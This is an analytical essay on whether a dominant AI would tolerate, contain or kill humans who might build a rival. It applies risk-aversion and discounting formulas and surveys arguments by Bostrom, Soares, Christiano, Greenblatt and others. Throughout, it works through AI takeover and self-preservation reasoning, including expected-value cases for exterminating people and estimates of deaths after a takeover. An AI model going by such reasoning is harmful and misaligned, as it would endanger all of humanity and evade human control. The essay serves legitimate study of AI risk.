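# Risk aversion, time horizons and a dominant AI's tolerance for small threats

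## The question and the quantities that decide it

An AI that had become the strongest power in the world could still be displaced, and people who write about AI risk disagree about what it would do to anyone who might displace it. In the simplest version, one AI controls the weapons, the factories and the computing hardware, and no one could beat it today. But people are still alive, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that some of them build a rival AI that defeats it. Would the AI accept that chance, take away people's means of building rivals, or get rid of the people?

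Whether a dominant AI tolerates small threats depends on its attitude to risk, how far ahead it plans, the dangers it can't remove, and what it gives up to suppress the threats. Most of these factors fit into one short formula.

### Dominance, and two ways to deal with a threat

A *dominant AI* is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that no other actor can at present overpower. Such an AI has roughly what Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom's other term, *singleton*, means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. A dominant AI might have the power to form a singleton but not have used it. The definition includes "at present" because an AI that nobody can beat this year may still lose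 in three hundred years.

A *residual threat* is a small remaining chance that someone or something takes the dominant AI's power away. To *contain* the threat is to leave its source in existence but unable to act on it. To *eliminate* the threat is to destroy the source. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost no damage. That would be containment, because the other nations would live on without their weapons, whereas killing their populations would be elimination. In the one-in-a-million case, an AI could contain people by controlling every chip factory and watching every large computer, but it would have to keep that up for as long as people existed, and it might make a mistake. Elimination needs no upkeep, but nobody can undo it, and it destroys whatever else the source was good for.

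### Attitudes to risk

Decision theorists usually begin with expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes an agent with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each way things might turn out. The agent prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a test in which an agent chooses between $40 for sure and a gamble with equal chances of $100 and nothing, which pays $50 on average. An agent that is *risk-neutral in resources* values a gamble at its average payoff, so it gambles. An agent that is *risk-averse in resources* values each extra dollar less than the one before, and it takes the $40 if this effect is strong enough.

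The paper recommends a form of risk aversion called *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), with u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how cautious the agent is. With α at 0.01, the paper's running example, the sure $40 has a utility of about 0.330. The utility of $100 is 0.632, so a half chance of $100 is worth 0.316. The agent therefore narrowly prefers the $40, but it would choose the gamble over any sure amount under about $38. Two features of this function matter for a dominant AI. Utility can't exceed 1, so an agent with $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995, and gaining the rest of the universe would add almost nothing. And choices between gambles don't depend on present wealth, so the agent doesn't take more risks as it gets richer.

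People behave as if they had a function of roughly this shape. Bostrom notes that a person typically won't stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state won't risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. He adds that an AI need not share this caution.

An agent's caution can also come from its decision rule, the way it combines good and bad outcomes into one verdict, independently of how much it values money. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Alice is cautious because of her utility function, and Bob because of his decision rule.

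In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the better outcome. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the gain by p itself. The function r expresses how much weight the agent gives to gains it may not get. If Bob's r(p) is p², a 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to him, so he takes the sure $40 even though he values every dollar equally.

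The two kinds of caution affect an AI that owns a planet differently. An AI like Alice soon has most of what it cares about, so a second planet hardly tempts it. An AI like Bob wants the second planet as much as the first, but still gives extra weight to the worst case. Behaviour in small gambles won't reliably distinguish the two, and it can be a very misleading guide to behaviour in large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem to this effect, which Buchak uses against the standard theory. Suppose an agent always refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich it is. If diminishing value is the whole explanation, the agent must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. Hardly any human would do that, but an AI trained to have CARA preferences might.

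### Time, and threats that come back

A *discount rate*, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which an agent values later outcomes less than earlier ones. At 10% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit now. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses the 10% rate to convert a lump sum of $394 into a permanent wage of about ten cents a day. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead outcomes still affect an agent's choices. As a rule of thumb, it is about 1/ρ years, which is ten years at a discount rate of 10% and a million years at a rate of one in a million.

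Bostrom distinguishes *step risks*, which come once, from *state risks*, which recur for as long as a situation lasts. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet faces a state risk, and his chance of being shot grows the longer he stays there. For an AI, the struggle to become dominant would be mostly a step risk. Living beside people who might build a rival is a state risk, with a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that the loss happens.

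If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and faces a single one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, it should give up at most a millionth of its resources to eliminate that chance. The same chance recurring every year can justify a far larger sacrifice.

### A formula for the price of safety

Let the AI receive a benefit v each year for as long as it stays in power. Write ε (epsilon) for the yearly hazard rate of the threat, and b for the *background risk*, the hazard rate that remains whatever the AI does about that threat. The chance that the AI is still in power after t years is e^(−(b+ε)t). Discounting multiplies the benefit by a further e^(−ρt). Adding up the whole future gives

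V = ∫₀^∞ v · e^(−(ρ+b+ε)t) dt = v/(ρ+b+ε).

Impatience and danger reduce the value of future years to the AI in exactly the same way, because it gets nothing from a year it doesn't care about or doesn't live to see.

Now let the AI remove the threat by giving up a share s of its resources, this year and every year after. The yearly benefit falls to (1 − s)v, but ε disappears from the denominator, so the future is worth (1 − s)v/(ρ+b). The largest share worth paying is the one that makes the two futures equally good:

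(1 − s)v/(ρ+b) = v/(ρ+b+ε), which gives **s = ε/(ρ+b+ε)**.

s is the threat's share of the total rate at which the future loses value. If ε and ρ + b are each one in a million per year, s is one half. The future is then worth 500,000 years of benefit with the threat and a million years without it. Such an AI should be willing to give up half of everything it has, permanently, to eliminate a danger that most people would never notice. This result depends heavily on ρ + b being tiny. If ρ + b is 1% a year, an ordinary figure for human planners, s drops to about one in ten thousand.

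The same steps give the value of partial measures. If containment cuts the hazard rate from ε to ε′, it is worth spending up to a share (ε − ε′)/(ρ+b+ε) of the AI's resources on it. In the example, containment that stops nine in ten of the possible rivals is worth 45% of those resources, and elimination is worth 50%. Any resources that elimination requires beyond containment therefore have to be justified by the remaining five percentage points.

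Economists use the same measure for human disasters. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measured the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the largest fraction of consumption that society would sacrifice "now and forever" to be free of it. In their model, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, can recur, and destroy a random fraction of consumption each time. If utility is linear and a single catastrophe destroys all consumption, their equations reduce to the formula for s, with the economy's growth rate subtracted from the discount rate. They also stress that willingness to pay is only the most that safety could be worth, and that whether to buy it depends on the price.

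Another closely related model, from philosophy, is Toby Ord's Simple Model, which David Thorstad studies in *High risk, low reward*. It assigns each century of human existence a value v and a constant extinction risk r, which makes the future worth v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of value, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Thorstad asks how much humanity should spend on its own survival, but the model also applies to any agent that wants to last.

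### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that value is linear in resources, so that giving up half of them loses half the value. This is the assumption most likely to be wrong for an AI with CARA preferences, and it can affect the direction of a result as well as its size. In the formula, a higher background risk b always lowers s. Martin and Pindyck found the opposite for a society whose relative risk aversion (a measure of how quickly the value of extra consumption falls off) is greater than 1. Such a society will give up more to avert one catastrophe when it also faces others, because the others leave it poorer in the future, which makes each remaining unit of consumption more valuable.

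The formula also assumes that the AI would lose everything if defeated. A victorious rival might leave it with something, or pursue goals that partly overlap with the AI's. If the AI expects to keep a fraction k of its yearly value after a defeat, the share of its resources worth giving up shrinks to (1 − k) times the original. In the example above, if the AI expected a rival to preserve half of what the AI values, it would give up a quarter of its resources rather than half.

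The last assumption is that the hazard rates stay constant forever. It affects the result more than one might expect, because small yearly risks add up.

### How small yearly risks add up

A threat with a one-in-a-million chance of striking each year has about a 0.01% chance of striking within a century and about a 1% chance within ten thousand years. The chance that it strikes at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which comes to about 63% over a million years. After ten million years, the AI's chance of still being in power is about one in 22,000, even if nothing else threatens it.

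Larger rates give more extreme results. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* considers a model in which civilisation faces a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction each year, which leaves about a 10^−43 chance of lasting a million years. It objects that this practically assumes long-lived advanced civilisations are impossible. The objection seems right to me for any constant rate, and it applies at least as well to a dominant AI.

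An AI that survives its first thousand years in power has presumably learned something about surviving the next thousand. *High risk, low reward* discusses a pattern of this kind, called the "time of perils", in which risk stays high for some centuries and then falls to a low level.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters. A contributor to another forum discussion, *the discount rate is not zero*, pointed out that a yearly risk reduces the value of the future much less if it may not exist than if it is known to exist. Suppose the AI thinks a threat of two in a million a year and no threat are equally likely. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a loss within a million years falls from 63% to 43%, and the share worth giving up in the earlier example falls from a half to a third.

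The 63% figure is a cumulative risk, which can lead to another error. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that it is a mistake to focus on cumulative risk when the relevant quantity is the risk in each period, and another to ignore background risk. An AI that suppresses all rivals this year removes only this year's one-in-a-million risk. To remove the whole 63%, it needs a measure that keeps working for a million years, and it must survive every other threat during that time.

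Writers who accept this arithmetic can still reach four different conclusions. The first is that a patient AI would eliminate even tiny threats, because it has so much future to lose. The second is that a secure AI would contain weak rivals and let them live, because containment gives it nearly all the safety for less effort. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues for a third, that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse in resources so that they prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over, though it concedes that this won't hold back an AI that is nearly certain to win. The fourth is that an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero, in which case a one-in-a-million threat gives a dominant AI no reason to act.

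## The case that a patient AI would eliminate even tiny threats

The case for elimination starts from how much value the future could hold. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians, who want the future to contain as many good lives as possible, should care far more about safety than about how fast humanity develops its technology. The same reasoning also applies to any other agent that adds up value over the long run, including an AI with goals no human would share.

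### What a small gain in safety is worth

Bostrom first made the case for settling the stars quickly. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars and that an average star could support about ten billion people. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

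Even losses on this scale matter little compared with the risk of never settling the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while what people do now might delay settlement by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth a delay of at least a thousand years. A dominant AI that reasoned this way could judge it worthwhile to spend a thousand years just making sure that nobody on Earth could threaten it.

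In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that such an AI could eventually own about 6 × 10^18 stars if its self-replicating probes travelled at half the speed of light, and about 2 × 10^20 if they travelled at 99% of light speed. The expansion of the universe would carry the rest out of range. To an AI that is risk-neutral in resources, a one-off, one-in-a-million risk of losing all these stars is as bad as losing between 6 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14 of them for certain. The lower figure is more than half the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, and the higher figure is twenty times that number.

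The AI's losses from suppressing people on Earth don't grow with these numbers, because people occupy one planet around one star. If the AI gave up the entire solar system to make itself safe from them, it would lose one star and save trillions on average. It should make the same trade for any one-off threat with a probability above about one in six billion billion. Even a millionth of the reachable universe is worth more than anything the AI could use up or destroy on a single planet.

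People who could build a rival would be one of the few dangers that a patient AI couldn't outlast. Bostrom argued that a unified power with no intelligent opponents, if it were patient and careful about catastrophes, could eventually settle much of the universe with no more technology than humanity already has. It could put off dangerous inventions and check each step before taking it, since natural disasters large enough to end it are rare. Waiting is much less useful against intelligent opponents, because they can use the time too.

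### Limited goals and endless safeguards

Bostrom argued that even an AI with modest aims could have a use for trillions of stars, and so a reason to worry about losing them. He described a failure he called *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent turns large parts of the universe into equipment for pursuing some goal and ruins humanity's future as a side effect. Suppose a factory AI has the goal of making at least one million paperclips, and makes them. If it reasons sensibly, it will never assign exactly zero probability to having made a mistake, because its memories or perceptions might be false. Making more paperclips lowers that probability a little and sacrifices nothing else the AI values, so it carries on.

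Changing the target doesn't solve the problem. An AI that wants exactly one million paperclips will stop making them, but it can keep reducing the chance of a mistake by counting them again, inspecting each one for defects, and building more computers to look for errors it has overlooked. The same is true if the target is anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000. Even an AI that wanted only to keep its reward signal at the maximum would benefit from another backup system or layer of defence.

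For such an AI, people who might overthrow it are one more possible cause of failure. Suppose its utility is 1 if it achieves its goal and 0 if it doesn't, and it estimates the chance of failure at one in a billion, mostly because of people. Getting rid of them would raise its expected utility by slightly less than a billionth, while leaving them alone wouldn't raise it at all. A limited goal can therefore leave an AI with nothing to use its resources for except reducing the risk of failure.

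This argument only works if the extra safeguards have no downside for the AI. Suppose its goal also includes a slight penalty for changing the world, and that killing everyone would incur a penalty of one millionth of the value of the paperclips. Killing everyone to remove a one-in-a-billion risk would then lose about a thousand times more value than it protected. Bostrom allowed for this by exempting AIs whose goals penalise plans with excessively wide effects. He was less hopeful about an AI that accepts any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. The first plan it thought of might be to maximise the chance of success, which would pass the test and bring back the original problem. That could happen, but he gave no reason to think that most ways of searching for plans would start with the most extreme one.

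### What restrains human powers

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom listed several things that might hold back a human organisation with a decisive advantage and asked whether each would also hold back an AI.

People are cautious about large gambles, and they often settle for what is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the payoff, or act out a social role without trying to maximise anything. An AI need not have any of these habits. People are also uncertain about what will happen. Successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate to do something irreversible and untried. A superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly.

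Conspirators also have to worry about each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power and disenfranchise the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five to the last fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the norms that stop this from starting. A single unified AI has no members who could turn on it. The last restraint is the harm a conqueror would suffer. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have been ruinous even for a country with a nuclear monopoly, but a large enough lead in technology could make conquest possible with few losses.

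Bostrom was asking whether a power would seize control, so his list applies less well to how it would treat people afterwards. The effort and resources needed to eliminate people seem like a weak restraint on an AI that nobody can resist. A single AI has no fellow conspirators to worry about, but members of a dominant group of AIs might, and the weaker ones might want a norm against destroying the weak. Better foresight could lead an AI either to eliminate people or to spare them, since an AI that predicts well might see that they pose almost no danger. The restraints that come from wants and decision rules depend on how developers build the AI, and Bostrom showed only that an AI could lack them, not that it would.

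### People as builders of the next rival

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, has given a reason for such an AI to target people in particular. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considered an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity. He argued that it could kill people while gathering resources, either by burning living things for energy or by enclosing the Sun to collect its power, which would freeze the Earth. He added that people could also threaten the AI, because having just built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might stand a chance against the first even if people by themselves did not.

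Soares thought killing people would probably be easier for the AI than making all of its infrastructure robust against whatever they built next. He also thought it would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, since they would be trying to subvert the monitoring. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked. If he is right, people's weakness does little to protect them, because they might still finish something strong before the AI notices.

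In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed how hard it would be for human intelligence agencies to police AI research. He thought a researcher needs only a personal computer, and can do some of the theory with pen and paper. A secret project could pose as ordinary software development, and exposing it would take careful analysis of its code by highly skilled people, so an agency could examine only a few suspects this closely. But most capable researchers leave a trail of papers, degrees and contacts, and reliable lie detection would make policing them far easier. An AI that could run a copy of itself for every programmer on Earth wouldn't face a shortage of skilled analysts. Soares compared killing people with policing them without estimating the resources either would take, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others replied to him that a powerful AI could guard against people with a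 negligible share of its resources.

In Bostrom's own takeover scenario, an AI's open bid for power might begin with a strike that kills everyone and destroys any automatic systems that could offer intelligent opposition. But Bostrom added that an AI sure of its invincibility might not target people directly, though they could still die when it covered the planet with solar panels and reactors. That exception is hard to reconcile with infrastructure profusion, in which an AI keeps adding safeguards because it is never completely sure of anything. An AI that acts on the slightest doubt will never be sure enough to leave people alone. If it instead disregards doubts below some threshold, it will eventually stop adding safeguards, but a one-in-a-million threat might fall on either side of that threshold.

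Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, made the wider case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fifth chapter discusses why an AI would wipe people out rather than leave them alone. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, they stress that people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The second claim matters more here, because an AI that cared about people would have something to lose by killing them.

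Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with other goals would manage to overthrow humanity, or what would happen before anyone built a superhuman one. If the AI is already dominant, only the question about goals still matters. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with natural selection, which favours organisms that survive and reproduce but left people craving ice cream. Kraus pointed out that no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and make changes.

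### Would a dominant AI reason this way?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that many different goals would lead an agent to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that two of the best-known attempts each give little support to the idea that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity.

In a 2015 paper, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled the universe as a set of regions and gave an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip out that region's resources whenever this lets it gain value elsewhere. If it cares about the region but can lose at most c there, it will still take the resources when the gain elsewhere is greater than c. An AI that saw people on Earth as a threat to trillions of stars would spare them only if c were very large. But c is an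 input to the model, and Thorstad noted that designers could give the human region a high weight, in which case the agent would move resources towards people.

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the other in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad answered by imagining Dreamland, a large network of situations where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the outside world, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either a capable agent would not be fooled by this, and counting options is a poor guide to what it would do, or people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad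 also cited the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argued that disempowering people might itself close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, a point that applies especially to killing them.

A more general objection is that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He suggested that developers might build something similar into an AI. It could estimate the probability γ (gamma) that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the value of the act by γ. If N is the value of the whole future, tolerating a one-off, one-in-a-million threat is worth about 0.999999N, while killing everyone is worth γN. The AI would tolerate the threat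 unless it was at least 99.9999% confident that humans would judge the killing not to be catastrophic. The size of N doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides. It is much harder to know whether anyone can train an AI to follow such a rule reliably, without the AI finding ways to manipulate people's judgments.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the case for elimination can still hold for AIs that are indifferent to people and maximise value over the long run, even if the theorems don't cover most agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that if a machine has no preferences about what happens to people, anyone who expects it to leave people alone must show that taking their resources wouldn't be worthwhile. Thorstad remarked that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, and he found the argument plausible but unoriginal.

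An AI that became dominant by force is also more likely than most to be of this kind. It has already disempowered humanity, so it either had no scruples about doing so or had scruples too weak to stop it. To continue Thorstad's example, we are now asking what someone who has robbed the bank will do about the witnesses. If people instead handed over power peacefully, we have no such evidence about the AI's character, and Thorstad's objection applies in full.

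Long-run maximising is a separate assumption, and Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* how much depends on it. A utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist can't always put safety first, because everyone now alive would die during a long delay, before the benefits arrived. An AI whose goals concerned its present owners, or a job due this decade, would likewise get little from distant stars. Ordinary discounting has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 1% a year, cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year. Bostrom's figure, without discounting, was over ten million years.

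### High stakes and the choice of method

Suppose that the AI is indifferent to people and maximises over the long run. With trillions of stars at stake, it would use almost any amount of resources to reduce the threat from people, but it wouldn't necessarily do so by killing them. If it were willing to use a star's worth of resources to kill people, it should be equally willing to use them to watch people, which would allow an enormous amount of surveillance. It should choose whichever method leaves the lowest total chance of losing everything.

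This makes high stakes dangerous for people if containment is good but imperfect. Suppose containment cuts the chance of a one-off threat from one in a million to one in ten million. A risk-neutral AI would still value removing the remainder at 6 × 10^11 stars or more. But an attempt to kill everyone might fail, or it might frighten people into finishing a rival they would otherwise never have built. To be better than containment in this example, the attempt would need a less than one in ten million chance of going fatally wrong. Very few plans are that reliable, and the AI would be carrying this one out for the first time.

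A threat that recurs every year justifies taking a much larger risk to eliminate it. Take an AI whose discount rate and background risk add up to one in a million a year. If containment leaves a further risk of one in ten million every year, the AI should accept up to about a 9% chance of immediate destruction to eliminate that risk permanently. If containment can reduce that risk to one in a billion a year, the acceptable chance falls to about 0.1%. The case for elimination is therefore strongest when the threat lasts for a very long time and the AI can't get much better at containing it.

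Even then, people on Earth may not threaten everything for that long. Bostrom pointed out that probes could carry copies of the AI's values, protected by error-correcting code, and use the stars they reached to serve those values without any contact with Earth. Once the probes had left at close to the speed of light, a rival built on Earth would have great difficulty catching up. It could still take the Earth, and perhaps the solar system, but most of the stars in the calculation would already be out of its reach.

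## The case that a secure AI would contain weak rivals and let them live

People are less of a danger to an AI whose wealth is mostly out of their reach, and the AI might be able to reduce the remaining danger with very little effort. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a sane being has no obvious reason to kill others unless they are a real threat to it, and that a very advanced AI could keep people well with negligible resources. But a patient AI might count even a one-in-a-million chance of defeat as a real threat. The case for containment therefore holds only if guarding people is so easy and reliable that killing them would gain the AI practically nothing, and if the AI has some small motive to spare them that outweighs this gain.

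### What it would take to guard people

Paul Christiano supplied most of the numbers for this case in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he complained that Soares hadn't argued quantitatively. Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner by letting its industry wreck the Earth's climate, and he thought keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He considered security a negligible factor for a very powerful AI. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he wrote, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity.

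Another participant in the discussion answered Soares's doubts about monitoring by saying that the AI could run several superintelligent guards for every person. The guards would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and they could also maintain people's habitat and control the technology in it. The AI would only be copying defences that it already used everywhere else.

A rough calculation supports both of them on how little energy it would take to keep humans alive and guarded. A human body uses about 100 watts. A trillionth of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, is almost 48 kilowatts each, and the AI would own many other stars. Nobody knows how much power a superintelligent guard would need, but these figures leave plenty of room for error.

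The one-in-a-billion figure is much less well supported, and Christiano didn't derive it. Suppose a guard misses a serious attempt to build a rival one time in a thousand. Three guards whose mistakes are independent would all miss it only one time in a billion. But guards that are copies of the same AI probably share its blind spots. If people have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a blind spot common to all the copies, adding more copies won't bring the risk below one in a million. The AI could use guards of different designs, but then it would have to worry about whether they would all stay loyal.

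### Guarding compared with killing

Five quantities decide which option is better for a risk-neutral AI, each measured as a share of everything the AI could ever have. Guarding takes a share g of its resources, leaves a chance r that people defeat it anyway, and loses a share d through slower expansion. Killing people loses whatever value m the AI places on their being alive, and carries a chance q that the attempt ends in the AI's own defeat. If we ignore the small amount of resources needed for the killing itself, the AI should guard people when

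m + q > g + r + d.

At Christiano's upper limits, g is a trillionth and r is a billionth. Leaving delay aside, the AI loses 1.001 billionths of its future by guarding people, and the remaining risk accounts for 99.9% of that loss. Using fewer resources for guarding would hardly reduce the loss, but making the guards more reliable would. If the stars last for billions of years, a month's delay adds less than a tenth of a billionth of the future to the loss.

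If m and q are both zero, the AI should still kill everyone, however tiny the gain. The chance q that the attempt backfires protects people less as the AI gets stronger, because machines that could guard eight billion people with a one-in-a-billion risk could probably also kill them with about as little risk. So for the strongest AIs the decision depends on m, which only has to exceed about a billionth for the AI to spare people.

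Christiano didn't say what period his one-in-a-billion chance covers. If the chance recurred every year, an AI whose discount rate and background risk add up to one in a million a year would lose about a thousandth of its future by letting people live. Its motive to spare them would then have to be about a million times stronger than if the chance arose only once. But this calculation assumes total defeat, and Christiano was describing serious inconvenience, which is a much smaller loss.

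### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

An AI might also kill people for reasons unrelated to security. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considered these alongside strategic reasons in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guessed that if AIs turned against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power, about half of the people now living would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

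Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate. AIs building as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and everyone would die as a by-product unless the AIs had some motive to prevent it. He thought that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Moving people into shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning their brains and running them as computer programs (*uploads*) might take only about a trillionth of the reachable resources.

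Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gave about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never got around to something that mattered so little to them. That gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.80). He then allowed for stronger motives, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources (about 30% likely), and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This left about a 25% chance that industry would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

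He added an 8% chance of many deaths, and a 4% chance of extinction, from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. His third cause was the takeover itself, including killing to hold on to power. If industry didn't cause extinction, he expected the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Together, the three causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, so the overall average is about half.

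On these figures, killing for strategic advantage adds only about five percentage points to the chance of extinction, and killing to prevent future rivals accounts for only part of that. The totals aren't very stable. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%. After publishing the notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of people to about 35%.

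### The strength of the AI's position

Greenblatt expected more killing from AIs that win narrowly. An AI without total dominance is still slightly threatened by people, so exterminating most of them might improve its chances of staying in power. A less powerful AI would also be less confident of taking over without killing more people. Christiano agreed that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict.

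The more secure an AI is, the less it gains by killing people. An AI with a 5% chance of losing power to people could gain up to 5% of its future by killing them, which is fifty million times what it would gain if the chance were one in a billion. A willingness to give up a thousandth of its resources to spare people would easily restrain the secure AI but would hardly affect the insecure one.

A weak AI has more to lose from trying to kill people, though, because it might need human workers and people could still retaliate. Greenblatt noted that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. The most dangerous AI may therefore be one that can reliably kill people but can't yet reliably contain them.

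*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly distinguishes the transition from what follows it. It argues that once AIs have an overwhelming advantage, they could keep people safe and harmless with a fraction of whatever resources they had allotted to humanity, so the danger of extinction lies mainly in the period before that. This period might last longer than most people expect. The first AIs as capable as humans might not know how to build a superintelligence that shared their goals, and might delay building one for decades while living alongside people who could still fight them.

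### Levin's objection

John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt and has argued that the outcome would be closer to all or nothing. He gave a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculated from these figures that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over.

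Levin doubted that people would wait for industry to kill them. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. He also compared a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

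The 89% seems to depend on what counts as a takeover. Counting only the 37% of futures in which more than 1% of people die, and assuming that half of people die in the middle group, gives (29 + 4)/37, or about 89%. A takeover that killed almost nobody would belong to the other 63%, so this calculation excludes the outcome we would expect if the case for containment is right. Greenblatt's average includes such takeovers, which may explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

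Levin's argument about resistance is also strongest for a weak AI, because an AI with several guards for every person could stop a revolt without killing all the rebels. A strong AI could choose how many people to kill, unlike a crashing airliner, which has no control over its angle.

Levin's other objection is harder to answer. When current AI systems defy people, he wrote, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona. A future AI in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so left it worse off. People would not be safe just because sparing them would take only a billionth of its resources, since it wouldn't be weighing gains and losses.

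### Why an AI might care slightly

If an AI does weigh costs, even slight concern for people could be enough for it to let them live. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy, and thought they could easily include some concern for the civilisation that created it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would want to let it die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no resources.

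Soares replied that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He also thought that an AI with some concern for "something kinda like humans" might replace people with an improved version, much as people who love nature might redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered. Another commenter thought that training on human culture could, by default, give an AI a norm of leaving existing beings alone. The AI would then have a reason not to trample on people who already exist, but no reason to create new ones or to improve anyone against their will.

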